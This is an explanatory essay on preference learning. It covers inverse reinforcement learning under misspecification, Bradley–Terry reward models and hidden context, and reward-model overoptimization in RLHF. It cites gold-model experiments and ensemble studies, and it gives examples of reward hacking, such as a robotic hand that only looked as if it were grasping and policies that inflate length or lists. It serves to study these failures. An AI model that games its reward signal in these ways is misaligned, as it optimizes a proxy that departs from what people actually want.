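Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, which assigns a value to each outcome, from a record of someone's actions. It usually assumes that people act optimally for their own rewards, apart from random noise. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans collected cases in which this assumption leads to false conclusions. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, an algorithm that assumes she knew will infer that she wanted a walk instead of a drink. If someone keeps forgetting his passwords, the algorithm will infer that he enjoys resetting them.

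In a simulation, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. The algorithm is given that the work takes 1 unit of effort and has to infer how much she values finishing. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or never, because waiting has no benefit and slightly lowers the reward. The usual model treats departures from rational choice as noise, so after six days of waiting it assigns a high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. When she does finish, the estimate returns roughly to its starting value, because the whole sequence fits this model only as noise. A second model also allows for people who give extra weight to immediate effort, and it never assigns a high probability to her not caring about finishing.

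Allowing more models of the chooser helped here, but the better explanation does not always predict more accurately. Suppose someone does a boring job for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. The theory that she enjoys boring work predicts 99% of her days correctly. The theory that she is working towards the goal predicts all of them if every detail is right, but it is less accurate than the first theory if it gets two days wrong. The difference matters if a shortcut to the goal appears, because only the second theory predicts that she will take it.

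Data from more varied situations would help with that case, but not with Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed. The theory that he values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations. Steinhardt and Evans argue that standard IRL would therefore miss his true values even with unlimited data from randomly chosen situations. They mention a proposal to rely on choices people make after reflection, which tend to be closer to their values.

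### The Bradley–Terry model

Developers of language models mostly infer preferences from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between two responses, the developer fits a reward model to their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score highly. The usual rule linking scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It gives each option a score u and sets

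P(A chosen over B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B))

The log odds in favour of A are then u(A) − u(B). People choose the better option 73% of the time if the scores differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) derives the rule by assuming that a person adds random noise to each score and picks the option with the higher total. Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss.

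Suppose that 60% of people gain 3 from option A over option B, 40% lose 10, and each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, based on their own benefit. A is worse on average by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3 = 2.2. Those who gain choose A 95.3% of the time and those who lose almost never do, so A wins 57.2% of all comparisons. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons therefore gives A an advantage of ln(0.572/0.428), or about 0.29.

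More comparisons only make the wrong answer more certain. If each comparison comes from a different person, A gets the higher score in about 91% of samples of 100 comparisons and in all but about three in a million samples of 1,000. With 10,000 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores runs from about 0.25 to 0.33.

The error comes from the model of the person, which gives everyone the same scores. If the data recorded each person's group, the best predictor would give A a probability of 95.3% in one group and nearly zero in the other. Scores that ignore the group cannot do this, so the class is misspecified, with an approximation error of about 0.57 in the Bradley–Terry loss. If the data do not record the group, the fit matches the observed 57.2% exactly and no specification test can detect a problem. The group plays the same role as soil quality in Theil's regression.

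A system trained on the fitted scores then inherits the fault as target misspecification. Its training objective says that A is better, so a more capable system with more training will show A more reliably. Compared with showing B to everyone, the results are:

| What the system learns from | What it shows | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled comparisons | A to everyone | −2.2 |
| The true average benefit | B to everyone | 0 |
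| Comparisons with each person's group recorded | A to the 60%, B to the 40% | +1.8 |

The third row requires knowing each user's group when the system is in use, as well as during training.

### Votes instead of benefits

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean information that influences choices but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the annotator was, how they read the instructions and which mistakes they made. They prove that with hidden context, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others.

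At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. If every pair appears equally often, each option's predicted average win rate therefore equals its observed one. An option with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the options in the same order as the observed win rates. The proof assumes nothing about why people chose as they did.

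With only two options, fitting one reward model to everyone's choices amounts to a majority vote. With three, the outcome can go against the majority. Suppose 60% of people rank A first, B second and C third, while 40% rank B first, C second and A third, and everyone chooses without noise. A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%. The fitted scores are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model prefers B, although most people rank A first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that reward learning inherits such violations of majority rule from Borda count.

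The order also depends on which options the developer compares. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines a win rate that weights each opponent by how often it appears in the comparisons. In this example, B ranks above A only if C makes up more than a fifth of the options sampled. The paper also bounds the distance between sample win rates and their limits, which shrinks as the number of users grows. More users therefore make the ranking more stable but don't bring it closer to the ranking by average benefit.

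Borda count ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it effectively replaces the benefit a person gets from each option with the rank of that benefit among the person's benefits from the other options. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on the users' comparisons would make the chatbot mention the grants less, which would help most users a little and badly hurt the few who need the money.

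Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two rankings agree if people's deviations from the average benefit are independent across options and follow the same distribution for each option, except for some unusual distributions. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) shows that if every hidden context agrees on the order of two options, the fitted scores put them in that order too. The errors therefore concentrate on questions that people disagree about.

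Borda count can also be defended as a goal because it limits the influence of extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But a developer who wants this limit should choose a voting rule deliberately, and developers who fit a Bradley–Terry model adopt Borda count without discussing it. Fitting the model also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, a known weakness of Borda count.

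The same 57.2% would arise if everyone gained 0.29 from A, and then A really would be better. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such data, even with unlimited comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) constructs populations whose pooled comparisons look like complete indifference, although one option has the highest average reward.

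### Preferences and mistakes

In these cases each person's choices still reflect their own benefits. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption too in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces that behaviour. If Bob smokes, he may value smoking and plan well, or he may not value it but be addicted.

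A common response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. They find that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit:

- The person has no preferences, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- She wants exactly what she does at every moment.
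- She wants the opposite of what she does and always picks the worst action.

They argue that a realistic explanation has to be longer because it must specify each bias in detail, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate or wine. They also show that reversing both the planner and the reward function gives an explanation of about the same length that attributes the opposite preferences to the person.

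They acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language. Their claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. The reversal result is firmer because it requires only a language that can express a double negation briefly. It resembles the case of swapped labels, where ERM has the same guarantee but returns nearly the worst predictor.

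They conclude that an algorithm needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about rewards or planners that nobody can deduce from behaviour. People often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, so they presumably share some of these assumptions. Even the weak assumption that people choose what benefits them more often than not rules out the first and third explanations and the reversed one. The second explanation, which implies that Bob values smoking, remains possible. Ruling it out requires other information, such as what Bob says about smoking or what doctors know about addiction.

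### Which errors in the rule are tolerable

No rule describes exactly how people choose, so a developer needs to know which errors matter. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) suppose that the learner assumes one rule while the person follows another. With unlimited data, the learner converges to a reward function that produces the observed behaviour under the assumed rule, much as an estimate converges to a pseudo-true parameter. They ask whether the learned reward function has the same best policies (ways of behaving) as the true one, and whether it ranks all policies the same way.

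How much error the learner can tolerate in its model of the chooser depends on the choice rule it assumes. The rule that people always act optimally tolerates no error. Under the Boltzmann rule, which extends Bradley–Terry choice to many actions, the learned reward has the right best policies as long as the real person takes each action at least sometimes and the best ones most often. It ranks all policies correctly only if the person follows the Boltzmann rule, though the learner may be wrong about how noisy the choices are.

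Suppose the supervisor who values a job at x² instead of x, the fraction completed, compares pairs of jobs. If her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with scores x², fitting the model recovers x², up to a constant. These scores rank any two jobs correctly, because x² rises with x. But they give a job that is equally likely to be untouched or complete an average of 0.5, and a job that is certainly 60% complete only 0.36. By the fair measure, x, the second job is worth more, at 0.6 against 0.5.

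A crowd may not meet even the weaker condition. In the worked example, the population treated as a single chooser picks A more often than B, although B is better on average.

Every standard rule fails if the learner has the wrong discount factor, the number by which people multiply a reward's value for each step of delay. Suppose the learner assumes 0.95 and the true value is 0.9. At 0.95, a payment of 95 for entering some situation and a charge of 100 for leaving it one step later cancel out, so the learner cannot tell from the data whether the reward function contains them. At 0.9, they are worth 95 − 90 = 5, and terms a thousand times larger are worth 5,000.

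In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how errors in the model of the chooser affect the learned reward function. They use a distance between reward functions that is 0 if the two rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. However small the error in the assumed discount factor, the distance between the learned and true reward functions is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. They also prove that, under any rule in which behaviour varies continuously with rewards, arbitrarily small changes in behaviour can lead to large errors in the learned reward function.

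This second result follows partly from the distance Skalse and Abate chose. Someone who gains 0.01 from A picks it 50.25% of the time, and someone who loses 0.01 picks it 49.75%. Their behaviour is almost the same but their preferences are opposite, so the distance is 1, even though neither person loses much if the learner confuses them. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their measure is strict and that others might allow weaker guarantees.

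*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It shows that a nearly correct model of the person can still lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward, but that under conditions it calls mild, the error is at most proportional to the model's divergence from the truth. Skalse and Abate object that it assumes a unique best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists in practice, and that it does not examine when its main technical condition holds.

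Simulations suggest that an unknown bias does more harm to inference than a known one. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared an algorithm that was given a correct model of each simulated person's irrationality with one that always assumed Boltzmann choice. The wrong assumption impaired inference far more than the differences between the biases did. For example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead may go for a small reward nearby because she does not see a larger one farther away, and an algorithm that assumes Boltzmann choice infers that she values the two about equally.

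### Proposed repairs

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single score. They tested this on comparisons that Anthropic had collected, half of them by asking which response was more helpful and half by asking which was less harmful. The reward model does not know which question the annotator answered. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into misbehaving:

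| Reward model trained on both halves | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over fixed values, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, ranked by its lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking responses by a pessimistic estimate, which penalizes those that annotators disagree about, and not from the distribution alone. Ranking this way is itself a normative assumption, and a reasonable one for harmful requests. It would not settle the worked case, because a normal distribution fitted to the 57.2% still gives A the higher mean, and we cannot tell from comparisons of a single pair which option people disagree about.

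Other repairs collect more information. In the worked case, asking people to rate options instead of comparing them would give the right average, −2.2, if everyone used the same scale. *PEBS* (2026) points out that annotators use a 0–100 scale differently, so a pooled model fits an average rater who matches nobody. It estimates each rater's habits separately and shrinks the estimates towards the group, similar to James–Stein estimation. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes personalized reward models, which fit separate scores for individuals or groups.

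*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proposes asking the same person to compare the same options several times. In the worked case, this would quickly separate people who nearly always choose A from people who almost never do. The size of the loss is harder to estimate, and it matters because B is better on average only if the 40% lose more than 4.5. Someone who loses 4.5 picks A by mistake about once in 91 comparisons, and someone who loses 10 does so about once in 22,000, so telling them apart takes many repetitions or many similar people.

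The method also infers how much people care from how consistently they choose, so it again depends on the Bradley–Terry rule. Suppose the 40% who lose 10 choose carelessly, as if their loss were only 1. Repeated comparisons would then give an average benefit of 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = +1.4, and A would win again. A wrong noise level is harmless when a learner studies one person, as Skalse and Abate proved, but it can reverse the result when the learner adds up estimates for people whose noise levels differ. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proposes estimating each person's noise level instead of assuming it. Choices between A and B are not enough for this, because a large loss with careless choices looks the same as a small loss with careful ones. The learner also needs comparisons whose stakes are already known, such as those between sums of money.

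## Telling the errors apart in learned reward models, since 2022

When a developer optimizes a language model against a reward model and the result disappoints, the reward model may have been trained on too few comparisons, it may have been too simple, or the comparisons may not have reflected what people want. These causes are hard to separate when the annotators are human, because nobody knows the true value of each response. Since 2022, researchers have therefore run experiments in which another model replaces the human annotators, so that they can look up the true value.

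### From comparisons to an optimized model

A reward model is usually a pretrained language model with an added output that gives a single score. After fitting it to people's comparisons of responses, developers use it to optimize the policy, the language model that writes the responses, in one of two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the policy and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning, usually with the PPO algorithm, adjusts the policy's parameters in small steps so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers often add a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the initial one.

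The same divergence measures how hard someone has optimized. Best-of-n returns a response n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as often as the initial policy does, where u is the share of the initial policy's responses that the response outscores. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the returned responses gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the "proxy gap" as the true objective minus the proxy reward, whatever its cause. To separate the causes, let the ideal score be the one that unlimited labels and an unlimited class would give. Then

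goal − learned score = [goal − ideal score] + [ideal score − learned score]

The bracket that contains the goal is the target part. It includes, for example, the difference between average benefit and the Borda count that pooled comparisons recover. The other bracket combines approximation, estimation and optimization error.

### A gold model in place of the annotators

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, removed the error that comes from labels that differ from the true target. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized a policy against each one and tracked the policy's gold score during optimization, in standard deviations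 above the initial policy's average.

The gold model supplies both the labels and the goal, so target error is zero by construction. In the worked example, this would mean treating the supervisor's x² as the goal. Such an experiment could measure the line's approximation error of 1/180 and the estimation error from a finite sample, but not the target error of 1/30 between x² and the credit people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mismatch between labels and human intent is a further problem that their setting does not capture. They cite a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball.

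The score of the small model kept rising under optimization, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gold score with

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β), and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Halving β doubles both the peak's height and its distance. The formula was chosen using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

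With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. A control separated estimation error from optimization error. Making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one did not change the gold score, but making one pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. The reward model was therefore limited by too little data rather than too little training. In the experiments on pretraining language models, by contrast, repeated text was nearly as good as new text for the first few passes.

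Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the reward model while keeping the training set at 90,000 comparisons. β fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count, so the gold score peaked later and higher for larger models. Lower approximation error may not explain all of this improvement, because a larger pretrained model may also learn more from the same comparisons. Policy size mattered less, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same divergence.

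Independent normal noise in the learned scores cannot explain the fall, because with such noise the expected gold score would keep rising with the learned score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. They give the example of a model trained on short answers that learns longer ones are better.

Suppose an answer of x pages has a value of 2x − x², which is highest at one page, and the training answers have lengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best straight line for these values is x + 1/6. Its approximation error is 1/180, as in the worked example, because the curve is the same one upside down. The line also ranks every pair of training answers correctly. Beyond one page it goes wrong:

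| Length in pages | Learned score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.17 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.17 | −3.00 |

Every label here is right, and more labels for answers of up to one page would not change the line. The error comes from a misspecified class combined with a change in the inputs that the optimizer causes.

### Low error on the data, poor behaviour afterwards

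A reward model can also fail when its training data do include the troublesome responses, if they are rare enough. Suppose the values of ordinary responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly. One response in 10,000 is of a bad kind with a value of −5, but the model gives it the top score. The model then ranks 99.98% of random pairs correctly, and a test on 1,000 pairs has only about an 18% chance of including a mistake. Best-of-n gives:

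| n | Chance of returning a bad response | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.53 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.43 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −1.74 |

With n = 10,000, the optimized policy is worse than the initial one, although the reward model's error rate on the initial policy's responses is still 0.02%.

A generalization bound could guarantee that error rate, but only for responses from the same distribution as the training examples, and optimization changes the distribution. Best-of-n returns any given response at most n times as often as the initial policy does, so its average error can be up to n times as large. For the bad responses in the table, this limit is 10% at n = 1,000, close to the actual 9.5%, and 100% at n = 10,000, which is uninformative. If the optimized policy can write responses that the initial policy never wrote, no such limit applies.

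Proofs about optimized policies need to assume coverage, meaning roughly that the data include enough of the responses that matter. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), Banghua Zhu and colleagues showed in 2023 that the maximum-likelihood reward converges when rewards are linear, but a policy trained on it can still fail. Training on a pessimistic version of that reward, which lowers scores where the data are thin, succeeds under a coverage condition. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) splits the policy's shortfall into concentration, optimization and generalization errors, and its result on optimization error also requires coverage.

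Test accuracy has the same weakness as the bound. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks measure accuracy on fixed pairs of responses, while training applies the reward model only to responses from the current policy. If the policy's responses differ substantially from the benchmark's, the measured accuracy may be misleading.

### What averaging reward models removes

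Comparing several reward models partly tests where their errors come from. As with the supervisors' ratings of workers, averaging reduces only the errors that are independent. If each model's error has a variance of 0.25, of which 0.05 is shared by all the models, averaging five models lowers the variance to 0.09. If 0.20 is shared, the variance falls only to 0.21. Disagreement between the models reveals only the independent part.

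In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of reward models, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters. The five reward models in each ensemble learned from the same comparisons and differed only in random seed, which set the starting values of the score output and the order of the data. The researchers compared combining the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. In some runs they also flipped 25% of the labels at random, because human annotators typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time. These random flips add no target error to the ranking, since the better response still wins three comparisons in four.

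In best-of-n sampling with reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold score over that of a single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones (the abstract gives a maximum of 70%). With noisy labels, the gold score still fell when the ensemble's scores were averaged, because one model that greatly overrates a response can raise the mean. The other two ways of combining scores showed no fall. In reinforcement learning they reduced the fall, and adding a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance.

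These gains are evidence that a good part of the error in small reward models depends on chance details of training. They don't measure all of the estimation error, because the five models learned from the same comparisons and may have picked up the same accidental patterns. They also can't reveal target error, which the gold model excludes.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on human comparisons for a summarization task and a dialogue task. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, with different random seeds, and fitted five reward models to each. The 25 reward models of a given size had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. The largest models averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about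 which of 16 responses was best. The comparisons had not determined how the models would score unusual responses.

They then measured how often a summary chosen by best-of-n beat one from the initial policy, according to a larger reward model:

| Reward model used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

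Varying the pretraining removed about a third of the single model's losses, and varying only the later training removed about a seventh. The larger model was trained on the same human comparisons as the models it judged, so it may share their errors. Further reinforcement learning lowered the win rate in more cases when the judge was a separate language model that had not been trained on those comparisons.

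Eisenstein and colleagues also found errors that every model in the ensemble shared. After reinforcement learning, about half of the dialogue answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length, although the summaries people preferred had been only slightly longer than those they rejected. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency with the source text, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

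These shared errors probably have different causes. The human data show no preference for lists, so the reward models seem to have extrapolated wrongly. The preference for longer summaries is real but small, and the models extended it far beyond the lengths in the data. The short factual summaries seem to result more from target error, since a summary that says little can be entirely consistent with its source. A better-fitted model of consistency would still reward such a summary, even though developers also want summaries to be informative.

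### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Aouad and colleagues reused the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They wanted a formula for the effect of data, which the 2022 experiments had not produced. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and, for each reward model, recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached for n up to 8,192.

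This peak grew with the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, that form explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M, so the results for that model do not distinguish √(log M) from log M. If the √(log M) form holds, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak as much as going from 300,000 to about 1.2 billion. The pattern persisted, with a slightly looser fit, when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

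Their theoretical model explains why more data helps so slowly. It treats responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best estimate for any other response is the average. The best possible policy therefore gains no more than the expected maximum of 2M draws, which is below σ√(2 log(1 + 2M)). This bound is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, even if every response is relevant to every prompt. A policy with KL divergence K from the initial one is also limited to a gain of σ√(2K). Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization can gain little.

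In this model the gold score levels off but does not fall. The proxy used in the proof is the average gold reward given the comparisons, so any policy's expected proxy reward equals its expected gold reward. This proxy already includes the correction that Smith and Winkler recommended for the optimizer's curse. A lack of data therefore cannot by itself explain a falling gold score. The proxy scores must also be too confident or extrapolate wrongly, as the line did for long answers.

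Newer results also weaken a 2022 finding by Gao and colleagues, who had weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss hold up equally well under optimization, however they reached that loss. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studied language models that write out a judgement, some after reasoning and some with only the answer. The reasoning models did better on fixed test comparisons, but this advantage usually reversed when the researchers optimized a policy against them, so accuracy on familiar data did not by itself predict how well a reward model worked in training. Gold scores improved with reward model size, even past the size of the policy. Partly trained reward models sometimes worked better than fully trained ones, much as early stopping can lower the population risk.

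Retraining the reward model on the optimized policy's responses reduces the mismatch between the responses it is trained on and those it scores. In the example of answer length, refitting the line to answers spread evenly between 0 and 2 pages gives a slope of zero, so the score no longer rewards extra length. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the final gold score by βd·log k. Three rounds would gain 1.10βd over a single round, and nine would gain twice that. The researchers did not test this prediction, and they expected it to hold only up to some maximum number of rounds.

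Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train the policy on the comparisons, and performance still rises and then falls. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites an earlier result that, under these methods, a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimizes less than a 1-billion-parameter model, whereas the 2022 experiments found that policy size had little effect.

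Target error is zero in all these newer gold-model experiments. Measuring it requires people to judge the optimized responses, and Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences as future work. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* provides some evidence for mild optimization. It reports that for WebGPT, OpenAI's question-answering model that browses the web, even best-of-4 significantly increased human preference for the answers. Best-of-4 has a divergence of only about 0.6, far below the levels at which gold scores tend to fall.

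Finding the point where human approval starts to fall would take many judgements. A researcher needs about 4,900 comparisons to detect reliably that people prefer one policy to another 52% of the time instead of 50%, and a curve needs such a measurement at many points. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the language model GPT-4o in place of human judges, citing cost and delay. It compares saved versions of the policy with one another and turns the win rates into a single rating. This shows whether GPT-4o's approval falls during optimization, but checking whether human approval falls at the same point would still require asking people about some of the same responses.
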